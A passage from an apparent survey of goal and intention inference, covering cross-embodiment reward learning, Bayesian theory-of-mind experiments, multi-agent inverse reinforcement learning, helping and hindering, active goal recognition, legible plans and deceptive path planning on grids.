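This is good evidence that a measure of progress can carry over to an unfamiliar body, but Zakka and colleagues already knew which task each video showed. To infer an actor's goal, an observer would need a separate measure for each candidate task, and could then check which one is rising, as the Osaka robots did with their own values.

The method also assumes that every demonstration succeeds. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, repeated the sweeping task with a mixture of good and bad demonstrations. They tried three ways of adding human judgments about quality, all simulated using the true reward. Learning features from demonstrations ranked in sets of three gave poor results. Two methods did better. One learns a reward from 5,000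 comparisons between pairs of demonstrations, and the other sorts 600 demonstrations into groups of similar quality and applies Zakka and colleagues' method, XIRL, within each group. For XIRL and these two methods, the table shows how often the learned reward ranked two new demonstrations correctly, and how well the medium stick learned from a reward trained on the other three bodies.

| How the reward was learned | Pairs ranked correctly | What the medium stick learned |
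|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful demonstrations only | 84% | To push in all three blocks quickly |
| XIRL, mixed demonstrations | 75% | Almost nothing, with no block brought near the zone |
| Comparisons between pairs | 85% | Much better, but not as good as the first |
| Groups of similar quality | 71% | Slightly worse than with comparisons |

With mixed demonstrations, XIRL apparently matched the end of a failed attempt to the end of a successful one, so its reward rose at the end of both. An observer that does this can't recognise failed attempts, which are often informative. For example, someone who pulls at a locked drawer and walks away wanted it open, although the last frame shows it closed. The ranking score was also a poor guide to how useful a reward was for learning. Sorting by quality gave the lowest score in the table but a far better learner than XIRL with mixed demonstrations.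 This is probably because a reward can rank whole attempts fairly well and still mislead the learner at a crucial moment.

#### From human videos to robots

Most recent work on the body problem tries to train robots on the huge supply of videos of people. Methods differ on how much human and robot bodies can share. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) reduces both human and robot movements to the paths of a few points across the image, which are meant to look alike whatever is moving. *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos* (2026) learns a shared set of codes for movements from videos that don't record the commands behind the movements. Its method outperformed all those it was compared with on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, after training on third-person videos of other robots.

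*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) argues that a network trained on both human and robot data needs some part specific to each body. If the network described an object in the same way whether a person or a robot was looking at it, and a shared second stage turned that description into an action, the person and the robot would have to act identically. But people in everyday videos move very differently from robots. The argument concerns actions, so it leaves open whether a person and a robot can share a description of the goal.

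*BATCH* (2026) warns that a model trained on both human and robot videos may learn to tell them apart and treat them separately, so that the robot learns little from the human videos. To prevent this, it proposes training on pairs of human and robot recordings that show matching behaviour. Sermanet and colleagues and Zakka and colleagues had found that useful matches can emerge without such pairs, but in much narrower tasks.

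*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) comes closest to inferring what the person wanted. It treats each step of a video as a short-term preference for the movement that came next, and uses this as a reward. With an hour of real-world practice, a robot's success rate on a task rose by more than 30%. As with the other results, success means that the robot learned the skill, which it could do without being able to tell which of several goals a person had.

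### What the actor does not know

The third difference, in knowledge, would remain even if the observer had the same body as the agent and stood in the same place. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, imagines a student named Harold who crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he tried anyway. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may only have wanted to use the drop box. Because his walk is the same in each case, the observer has to infer his beliefs and desires together.

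Suppose tea is at A and coffee is at B on the grid, and the observer knows that someone recently swapped them. The actor moves right and then up, so it is probably heading for B. An observer that assumes the actor knows about the swap will conclude that it wants coffee. But if the actor missed the swap, it is going where it last saw the tea.

| Chance that the actor knows about the swap | Probability that it wants coffee |
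|---|---|
| 100% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.26 |

At 50%, the observer can't infer from the movement which drink the actor wants, although it can still infer where the actor is going. An observer that ignores the false belief can be confidently wrong, and would become more confident if it saw the rest of the walk.

To avoid this, the observer computes a joint posterior over goals and beliefs:

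P(G, b₀ | actions) ∝ P(G, b₀) × Π P(aₜ | bₜ, G)

Here b₀ is the actor's initial belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as "the tea is at B". The product runs over all the observed actions, and bₜ is the actor's belief when it chooses action aₜ. The observer updates this belief with Bayes' rule, using what the actor could have seen from its position. To get the probability of a goal alone, the observer adds up the results for that goal across all possible beliefs.

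### The food-truck experiments

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people reason this way. In their scenario, a student leaves his office to get lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

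The 16 participants judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had believed that the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. They therefore inferred that his goal was a truck that wasn't there. An observer that assumes the student knows where every truck is can't reach this conclusion, because nobody would go looking for a truck he knew wasn't there. It would have to treat the detour as a mistake by someone who wanted Korean food all along.

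In the full model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs accordingly, and chooses by the softmax rule, with a small penalty for every step. The researchers compared it with three simpler models. In the first, he always knows the truth, and in the second, walking carries no penalty. The third uses only features of the movement, such as whether he is approaching a truck, with weights fitted to the participants' answers. The table shows each model's correlation with people's judgments. The first two columns cover 73 scenarios like the one above, and the last covers a second experiment, in which participants inferred where three food carts stood.

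| Model | What the student wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Features of the movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving beliefs out of the model also made its estimates of desires worse, as the tea and coffee example suggests. An earlier version of the experiment, in Baker's thesis, also tested a model in which the student has beliefs but never updates them. Its correlation with people's judgments of desire was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the full model, so the model also needs to let the student's beliefs change.

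The evidence for the details of the full model is weaker. The movement features predicted people's judgments of belief almost as well as the full model did, although their predictions fell mostly into two clusters and people's answers varied more. The scenarios also belonged to seven basic types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. The full model captured how checking the far spot affected what people thought the student wanted, but it didn't predict the remaining differences within a type, including any effect of the exact layout.

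Beliefs were harder to predict than desires in both versions. Baker suggests this is because actions often point directly at a goal. A thirsty person's hand moves towards the glass, but no movement shows so directly what she thinks is in it. Doering and colleagues' trained network had similar difficulty with pedestrians who wrongly believed that places were closed.

### When the actor knows more

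An actor may also know something that the observer doesn't, so its behaviour is evidence about the world. Suppose the observer knows that the actor wants A, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a wall between (1,0) and (2,0) that only the actor can see. After the actor moves right and up, the observer raises this estimate to about 20%, because the wall would make the detour sensible. Similarly, if the student looks at a food cart and walks on, the observer can infer that it was probably not his favourite, or it was closed.

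Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied when people think such evidence is worth waiting for. In their treasure-hunt game, the player has to fetch a particular chest, and a red or blue barrier may block the way. To pass it, the player needs an amulet of the same colour, which only one wizard of that colour has. Another agent knows which wizard has the amulet but may want a different chest. At each step, the player can watch this agent for a small penalty or move for a larger one.

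The researchers' model infers the other agent's goal and beliefs jointly and estimates how useful it will be to watch the agent's next moves. It keeps watching only while the expected net benefit is positive. The number of steps it watched correlated at 0.83 with the number that people watched, about as high as the agreement between two halves of the participants (0.8). On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, until the agent turned towards one of the wizards. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for 7 steps. On another map, they stopped after about 4 steps, once it was clear that the agent wanted a chest that needed no blue amulet and so would not lead them to the right wizard.

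The players knew that the other agent was an expert. Otherwise, they would also have had to infer how much it knew, since an agent that walks past a wizard may know that he has no amulet or may not know who has one.

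## Actors who respond, cooperate or conceal

The other agent in the treasure-hunt game walked to its chest whatever the player did. Many actors instead consider what others will do. Suppose two friends want to meet on the grid, at A or at B, and can't communicate. Each cares only about where the two of them end up. The table shows the actor's reward, and its friend gets the same reward.

| | Friend goes to A | Friend goes to B |
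|---|---|---|
| Actor goes to A | 3 | 0 |
| Actor goes to B | 0 | 1 |

If the actor thinks its friend will go to A with probability p, going to A is worth 3p and going to B is worth 1 − p, so A is the better choice only if p is above 1/4. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, an actor that puts p at 10% goes to B 65% of the time, although it would rather meet at A. An actor with the opposite preferences, which gets 1 for meeting at A and 3 for meeting at B, also goes to B 65% of the time if it puts p at 60%. An observer that doesn't know what the two actors expect can't tell them apart, however often it watches them.

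A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to situations like this. Each agent has its own reward function and policy, all agents act at once, and the next state depends on their combined actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. In the friends' game, always meeting at A and always meeting at B are both equilibria.

In an equilibrium, every agent's expectations about the others are correct. An observer that assumes equilibrium can therefore use the others' behaviour to work out what each agent expects. It still can't conclude that two friends who always meet at B prefer B to A, because neither would gain by going to A alone.

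### Inferring rewards in games

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) extends the feasible reward set to games. In a game, this set contains every combination of reward functions, one per agent, under which the observed policies form an equilibrium. The ambiguities of the single-agent case, including potential-based shaping, remain, and games add another.

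If the observer sees both friends go to A, it learns only that neither would gain by going to B alone, not what either would get if the other went to B. Freihaut and Ramponi describe the same situation as a hunt and give two sets of rewards that fit the observed behaviour. In one, the players get 2 for meeting at A, 0 for missing each other and −1 for meeting at B. Going to A is then best whatever the other does, so an observer that adopts these rewards will predict that the actor goes to A even when its friend is certain to be at B. The other set creates new equilibria in which the two go to different places.

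A single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, but a game's equilibria can differ in value, as the two meeting places do. To require that the inferred rewards fit every equilibrium of the true game, the observer would have to know all of those equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to entropy-regularised games, in which players earn a bonus for randomness. Each player then follows a softmax rule, given how the others behave. They rely on the game having only one equilibrium, which requires enough randomness. For example, if both friends have β = 4, they can still settle into either going to A almost always or going to B about 97% of the time.

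The randomness also gives the observer more to work with, because it sees how often each player chooses each action. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one player goes to A 78% of the time and the other 89%, which fits the friends' rewards if β is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. Let u be the advantage of A over B when the other friend is at A, and v the advantage of B over A when the other is at B. If the observer knows both values of β and knows that the friends have the same rewards, it can write

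0.89u − 0.11v = ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 = 2.53

0.78u − 0.22v = ln(0.89/0.11) / 1 = 2.09

The solution, u ≈ 3 and v ≈ 1, is correct. The observer learns these differences but not the four rewards. The method also works only if the friends differ in how carefully they choose. If their values of β were equal, they would behave alike and the two equations would be the same.

If the friends' rewards may differ, each friend contributes only one equation. In general, when the actor has policy μ and the other player has policy ν, the observer can recover only an average:

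Σ ν(b | s) r(s, a, b) = log μ(a | s)/β + V(s) − γ Σ ν(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

The sums run over the other player's actions b and, on the right, also over the next states s′. This is the single-agent formula with the reward averaged over what the other player usually does. For the first friend, u = 3 and v = 1 fit about as well as u = 2.6 and v = −2. If the other friend starts going to B every time, the predicted probability that the actor will go to A is 38% under the first pair and 73% under the second.

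Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and the reward is a sum of two parts, one for each player's action. The friends' game does not fit this case, because the value of going to A depends entirely on where the other friend is. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives more general conditions for zero-sum games and uses a feasible set of rewards when those conditions do not hold.

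#### How much data the observer needs

Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of samples an observer needs if it can try any combination of actions in any state. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds for two players are

without randomness: γ²R²S·A₁A₂ / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

with softmax players: γ²R²S·A₁A₂ / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²Δ⁴)

R is the largest possible reward, S the number of states, and A₁ and A₂ the numbers of actions. The error ε is the most that any player could gain by changing its policy, and Δ is the probability of the rarest action. Each added player multiplies the number of action combinations, so five players with four actions each have 1,024. If the rarest action becomes ten times rarer, the second bound grows 10,000-fold. These are upper limits, and a better method might need less.

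Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, find the exact rates at which an observer can estimate the set of payoffs consistent with two players' behaviour in a single-round game. They show that this can be impossible if the players are in exact equilibrium. For example, if an actor always goes to A, then A must be at least as good as B. If it goes to B once in a million times, the two must be equally good, because otherwise it would never choose the worse one. No finite record can rule out such a rare action, so the observer can't tell which set of payoffs is correct.

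The problem becomes solvable if every action a player uses has some minimum probability, or if players may fall short of their best response by a small amount α. In the second case, the observer needs on the order of (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) observations, where n is the number of actions, ε the permitted error in the rewards and δ the risk of failure. For small ε, no method can do better in the worst case. If α is ten times smaller, the observer needs about ten times as many observations.

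*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when all agents share one reward function and act as a perfect team, the feasible set has almost the same form as for a single agent. But an observer that treats the two friends as a perfect team will conclude from their meetings at B that they like B at least as much as A.

#### Leaders and followers among mice

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, use recordings alone to separate an agent's preferences from its expectations of other agents. Their method computes the long-term value of each action, averaged over what the agent believes the others will do, and searches for rewards that make the observed actions more valuable than randomly chosen ones. In practice, it assumes that the agents' beliefs match how the others actually behaved.

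In simulated games with continuous movement, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.83 when two agents cooperated to cover two landmarks. When one agent tried to keep another from a target, the correlation was 0.72 for the agent seeking the target but only 0.34 for its opponent.

Zhang and colleagues then studied pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own location, while the follower's depended more on being close to its partner. The difference in how much they valued closeness was statistically significant, though there were only five pairs. However, the follower may value closeness only because it has to be where the leader is to get the reward. The researchers allowed inferred rewards to depend only on the two mice's positions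 and the distance between them. They left inferring each animal's beliefs together with its rewards to later work.

### Helping and hindering

Sometimes what an actor wants is for another agent to succeed or fail. The learner in MOSAIC-MR's pendulum task helped its partner because its own reward happened to change with the partner's goal. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, define such a goal directly. If agent j has a social goal towards agent i, its reward is

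Rⱼ = ρ E[Rᵢ] − cost of j's action

E[Rᵢ] is the reward that j expects i to get, and ρ is how much j cares about it. j is a helper if ρ is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. The definition doesn't depend on any particular movement, so pushing someone can help or hinder them, depending on where they want to go. On the grid, an actor that moves up from (1,0) may just be making way for someone behind it who is heading for A.

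To recognise a helper, the observer has to infer both agents' goals together. Ullman and colleagues used 24 animations to test whether people do this. The animations showed a small and a large agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and, in half the scenes, move a boulder. In one scene, it cleared the small agent's path to the flower and then pushed it onto the flower. At each of four stopping points, 20 adults judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering.

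The researchers compared inverse planning with a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. The table shows how well each model's probabilities correlated with people's judgments.

| Goal of the large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cues were enough to recognise that an agent wanted an object or had some social goal, but often not enough to tell helping from hindering. The cue model had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers fitted its weights to the participants' answers. When they fitted it to scenes without a boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42. For the complete animations, inverse planning gave the highest probability to the goal that participants favoured in 23 of the 24 scenes.

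The model's judgements differed from people's more often early on. In one scene, the large agent pushed the small one once towards the flower and then left for the tree. People saw this as helping. The model didn't classify it that way, because the small agent was already so close that a helper wouldn't have needed to push it. People also help others with goals they are unlikely to reach, whereas the model's helper acts only if there is some chance of a real reward. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a helper might also care about how well placed the other agent is, which would explain helping someone who then fails.

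### Reasoning about each other's reasoning

A helper needs a model of the agent it helps, and that agent may have a model of the helper. These models can nest without end, as in "I believe that you believe that I believe". Ullman and colleagues stop at the first level. Their small agent assumes that others move more or less at random, and their large agent predicts the small one correctly. Self-other modelling also avoids endless nesting, by assuming that the other player already knows the agent's goal.

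Level-k models make the depth of reasoning explicit. A level-1 agent assumes its partner follows some simple rule and responds to that, a level-2 agent assumes its partner is level-1, and so on. Suppose the simple rule in the friends' game is to go to A 10% of the time, and every agent follows the softmax rule with β = 1. A level-1 actor then goes to B 65% of the time, a level-2 actor 40% and a level-3 actor 20%. All three have the same preference for A, so an observer that assumes the wrong depth can mistake a difference in reasoning for a difference in goals.

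The computation needed grows quickly with the depth of the model. If each agent considers three possible goals for the other at every level, four levels give 81 combinations, before counting any uncertainty about the world. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) discusses interactive POMDPs, in which an agent keeps probabilities for the hidden state of the world and for what others believe about it. The computation needed to solve them probably grows doubly exponentially, even under some simplifying assumptions, so most researchers group similar states or use random sampling.

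The oldest shortcut is fictitious play, which Albrecht and Stone trace to 1951. Each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has in the past. This works against an opponent with a fixed strategy, but one that learns may change its strategy by the time the record is long enough to trust.

Acting on a model can also change the opponent's behaviour. Nashed and Zilberstein point out that an agent that exploits a weakness immediately may reveal what it has learned and lose the chance to exploit the weakness later, when more is at stake. They also complain that few studies measure how much an agent gains from its model, rather than how accurately the model predicts.

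### Recognising goals during one's own task

*Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measures the gain from recognising another agent's intentions. In its game, two agents collect materials such as wood, iron and grass, and use them to make items. Materials are scarce, so it helps to know what the other agent is making, which may be several things at once.

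Their agent, IGR, first learns a separate policy for each possible item. While playing, it works as follows:

1. After each action by the other agent, it computes how surprising the action would be under each policy, as −log π(a | s). It keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent actions.
2. It treats every item whose average surprise is within a fixed margin of the lowest as a current goal. This takes one policy per item, where a policy for every combination of five items would take 32.
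3. It simulates many possible continuations of the game and picks its own next step from the results. In the simulations, the other agent pursues whichever inferred goal currently has the highest value until it finishes or can no longer succeed.

The researchers tested IGR with four kinds of partner in ten scenarios, in which the agents were indifferent to each other, allied or opposed. Each item made was worth one point. IGR scored higher than a planner that ignored the other agent in all 40 combinations, by 0.79 points on average. On average, it scored only 0.20 points less than a planner that knew the other agent's goals from the start. In eight combinations it scored higher than the informed planner, probably because assuming that the other agent pursues one goal at a time led to better predictions of some partners.

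In one scenario, the other agent's goal was to make a stick, but IGR's list of possible goals contained only cloth and planks. IGR still did better than the planner that ignored the other agent. Planks and sticks both need wood, so a wrong guess about the goal gave a partly correct prediction of what the other agent would take. A partly correct prediction can be enough for an observer with its own task.

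### Choosing where to look

An observer can also act to learn the actor's goal. Suppose it can't see the grid but can place one sensor, which shows whether the actor has passed a particular cell. The actor is equally likely to want A or B, and is equally likely to take any of the shortest routes to its goal.

| Sensor at | Chance that it detects an actor going to A | Chance that it detects an actor going to B | Observer's chance of guessing correctly |
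|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| (3,0) | 100% | 7% | 96% |

The sensor at (1,0) is more likely to detect something, but the one at (3,0) is more useful. A non-detection is also evidence, because if either sensor detects nothing, the actor must be going to B.

Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, use a similar example to introduce an observer that moves around and looks for the actor. The observer keeps a joint probability j(s, g) that the actor is at s and wants g. After each step it updates this to

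j′(s′, g) ∝ P(o | s′, u) Σ P(s′ | s, g) j(s, g)

where the sum runs over the actor's possible earlier positions s, u is the observer's own position, and o is what it saw, which may be nothing. The observer then looks for moves that raise Σ b(g)², where b(g) is the total probability of goal g. This measure is 0.5 when two goals are equally likely and 1 when the observer is certain.

The test used grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see at most five cells ahead. The actor planned its route using hidden costs, so it often seemed to take detours. The table shows how often the observer gave the true goal a probability above one half by the time the actor arrived.

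| Observer | Small grid, starts near | Small grid, starts far | Large grid, starts near | Large grid, starts far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive inference, random movement | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Passive inference, finds and follows the actor | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Joint update, goes to the actor's likeliest position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Joint update, plans ahead by simulation | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

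Much of the improvement came from inference rather than movement. The passive method used only sightings of the actor, while the joint update also used cells seen to be empty. Given the same observations, the joint update did better in every setting. Planning ahead helped mainly when the actor started nearby. On large grids, the planner searched only about four steps ahead on average, which was often too few to reach a sighting, so heading for the actor's most likely position worked better.

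Zhang and colleagues assume that the actor doesn't notice the observer or doesn't care, but a person followed around a building by a robot would probably notice and care.

### Actors who make their goals easy to read

An actor that knows someone is watching can choose its route based on what it will reveal. An actor going to B can do this without taking a longer route, because going up the left side first and going along the bottom row first both take 8 steps. The table shows the probability that an observer using the softmax calculation with β = 1 assigns to B.

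| Steps taken | Up the left side | Along the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Above 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 4 | Above 0.99 | 0.13 |

Researchers call behaviour legible if it makes the actor's goal easy to distinguish from the alternatives. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström measure legibility by how close the observer's probabilities come to certainty about the true goal, averaged over the stages of the plan. Giving early stages more weight rewards plans that reveal the goal quickly. Their method uses an ordinary planner to produce several different plans for the goal, runs goal recognition on each, and selects the most legible.

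Legible plans are often less efficient, and in some tasks no plan shows clearly which goal the actor has. Persiani and Hellström found that they had to limit how much efficiency a robot could give up. Some loss can be worthwhile, though. They describe experiments by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which a robot arm curved its movements away from objects that weren't its goal. When people had to act on their guess about the robot's goal, legible movements made the collaboration more fluent, and people preferred them to the most efficient ones.

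The robot has to predict what the observer will infer about its goal, which Persiani and Hellström call a second-order theory of mind. If the observer understands the task differently, the robot must choose a plan that is legible given the observer's understanding. For example, a robot that goes up the left side to signal goal B will fail if the observer believes there is a wall across the bottom row, because the same detour then makes sense for goal A.

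### Misleading routes

An actor can use the same prediction to hide its goal. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), most work on deceptive planning uses goal recognition this way, to choose actions that keep the true goal from standing out. It describes how Masters and Sardina applied this to routes, assuming a naive observer that doesn't suspect deception. A step is deceptive if the true goal is no more probable after it than some other goal. Every path has a last deceptive point, even if it is only the start. Once the actor is close enough to the goal, deception is no longer worthwhile, and the actor should go straight there.

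*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) distinguishes two styles of deception. An actor that exaggerates heads for a decoy, and an actor that is ambiguous keeps all the goals about equally probable for as long as it can. For exaggeration, the actor tries to minimise

1 + P(true goal) − P(most probable other goal)

while still reaching its true goal. The measure runs from 0, when the observer is certain of a decoy, to 2, when it is certain of the truth. After four steps along the bottom row, an actor going to B scores 1 + 0.13 − 0.87 = 0.26. After four steps up the left side, it scores almost 2.

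Whether a route exaggerates or is ambiguous depends on how the observer reasons. The softmax observer assigns A a higher probability with every step along the bottom row. An observer that uses Masters and Sardina's simplified score gives A and B equal probability up to (4,0), since that score can never give A the higher probability. For both observers, (4,0) is the last deceptive point, with four of the eight steps remaining, and the next step leads away from A.

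An actor going to A must take a longer route to deceive the observer. If it moves right and then up twice, the softmax observer gives B a probability of 0.95, but the actor then needs 8 steps to reach A instead of 4. Earlier researchers weighed this kind of detour against the benefit of misleading the observer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) notes that studies with people have confirmed that such paths deceive them.

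An observer that suspects deception can allow for it in the same way as for a style. Suppose it thinks half of the actors going to B behave exactly like actors going to A until they reach (4,0). After four steps along the bottom row, it gives B a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.13. If it thinks all of them do this, it gives B 0.50, because it learns nothing from those four steps. Allowing for deception keeps the observer from becoming confident in the wrong goal, though it still can't identify the hidden one.

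An observer can't easily tell from a single trip how much deception to expect. Repeated trips help, because the observer can compare each route with where it ended. The actor can then adapt to what the observer has learned. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) examines this contest.

The observer can also move its sensor. The sensor at (3,0) was the better choice for an actor that ignored it, but an actor that walks along the bottom row to hide that it is going to B triggers it just as an actor going to A would. A sensor at (4,1) would detect the deceptive actor one step after its last deceptive point, and an actor that walks straight to A never enters that cell.
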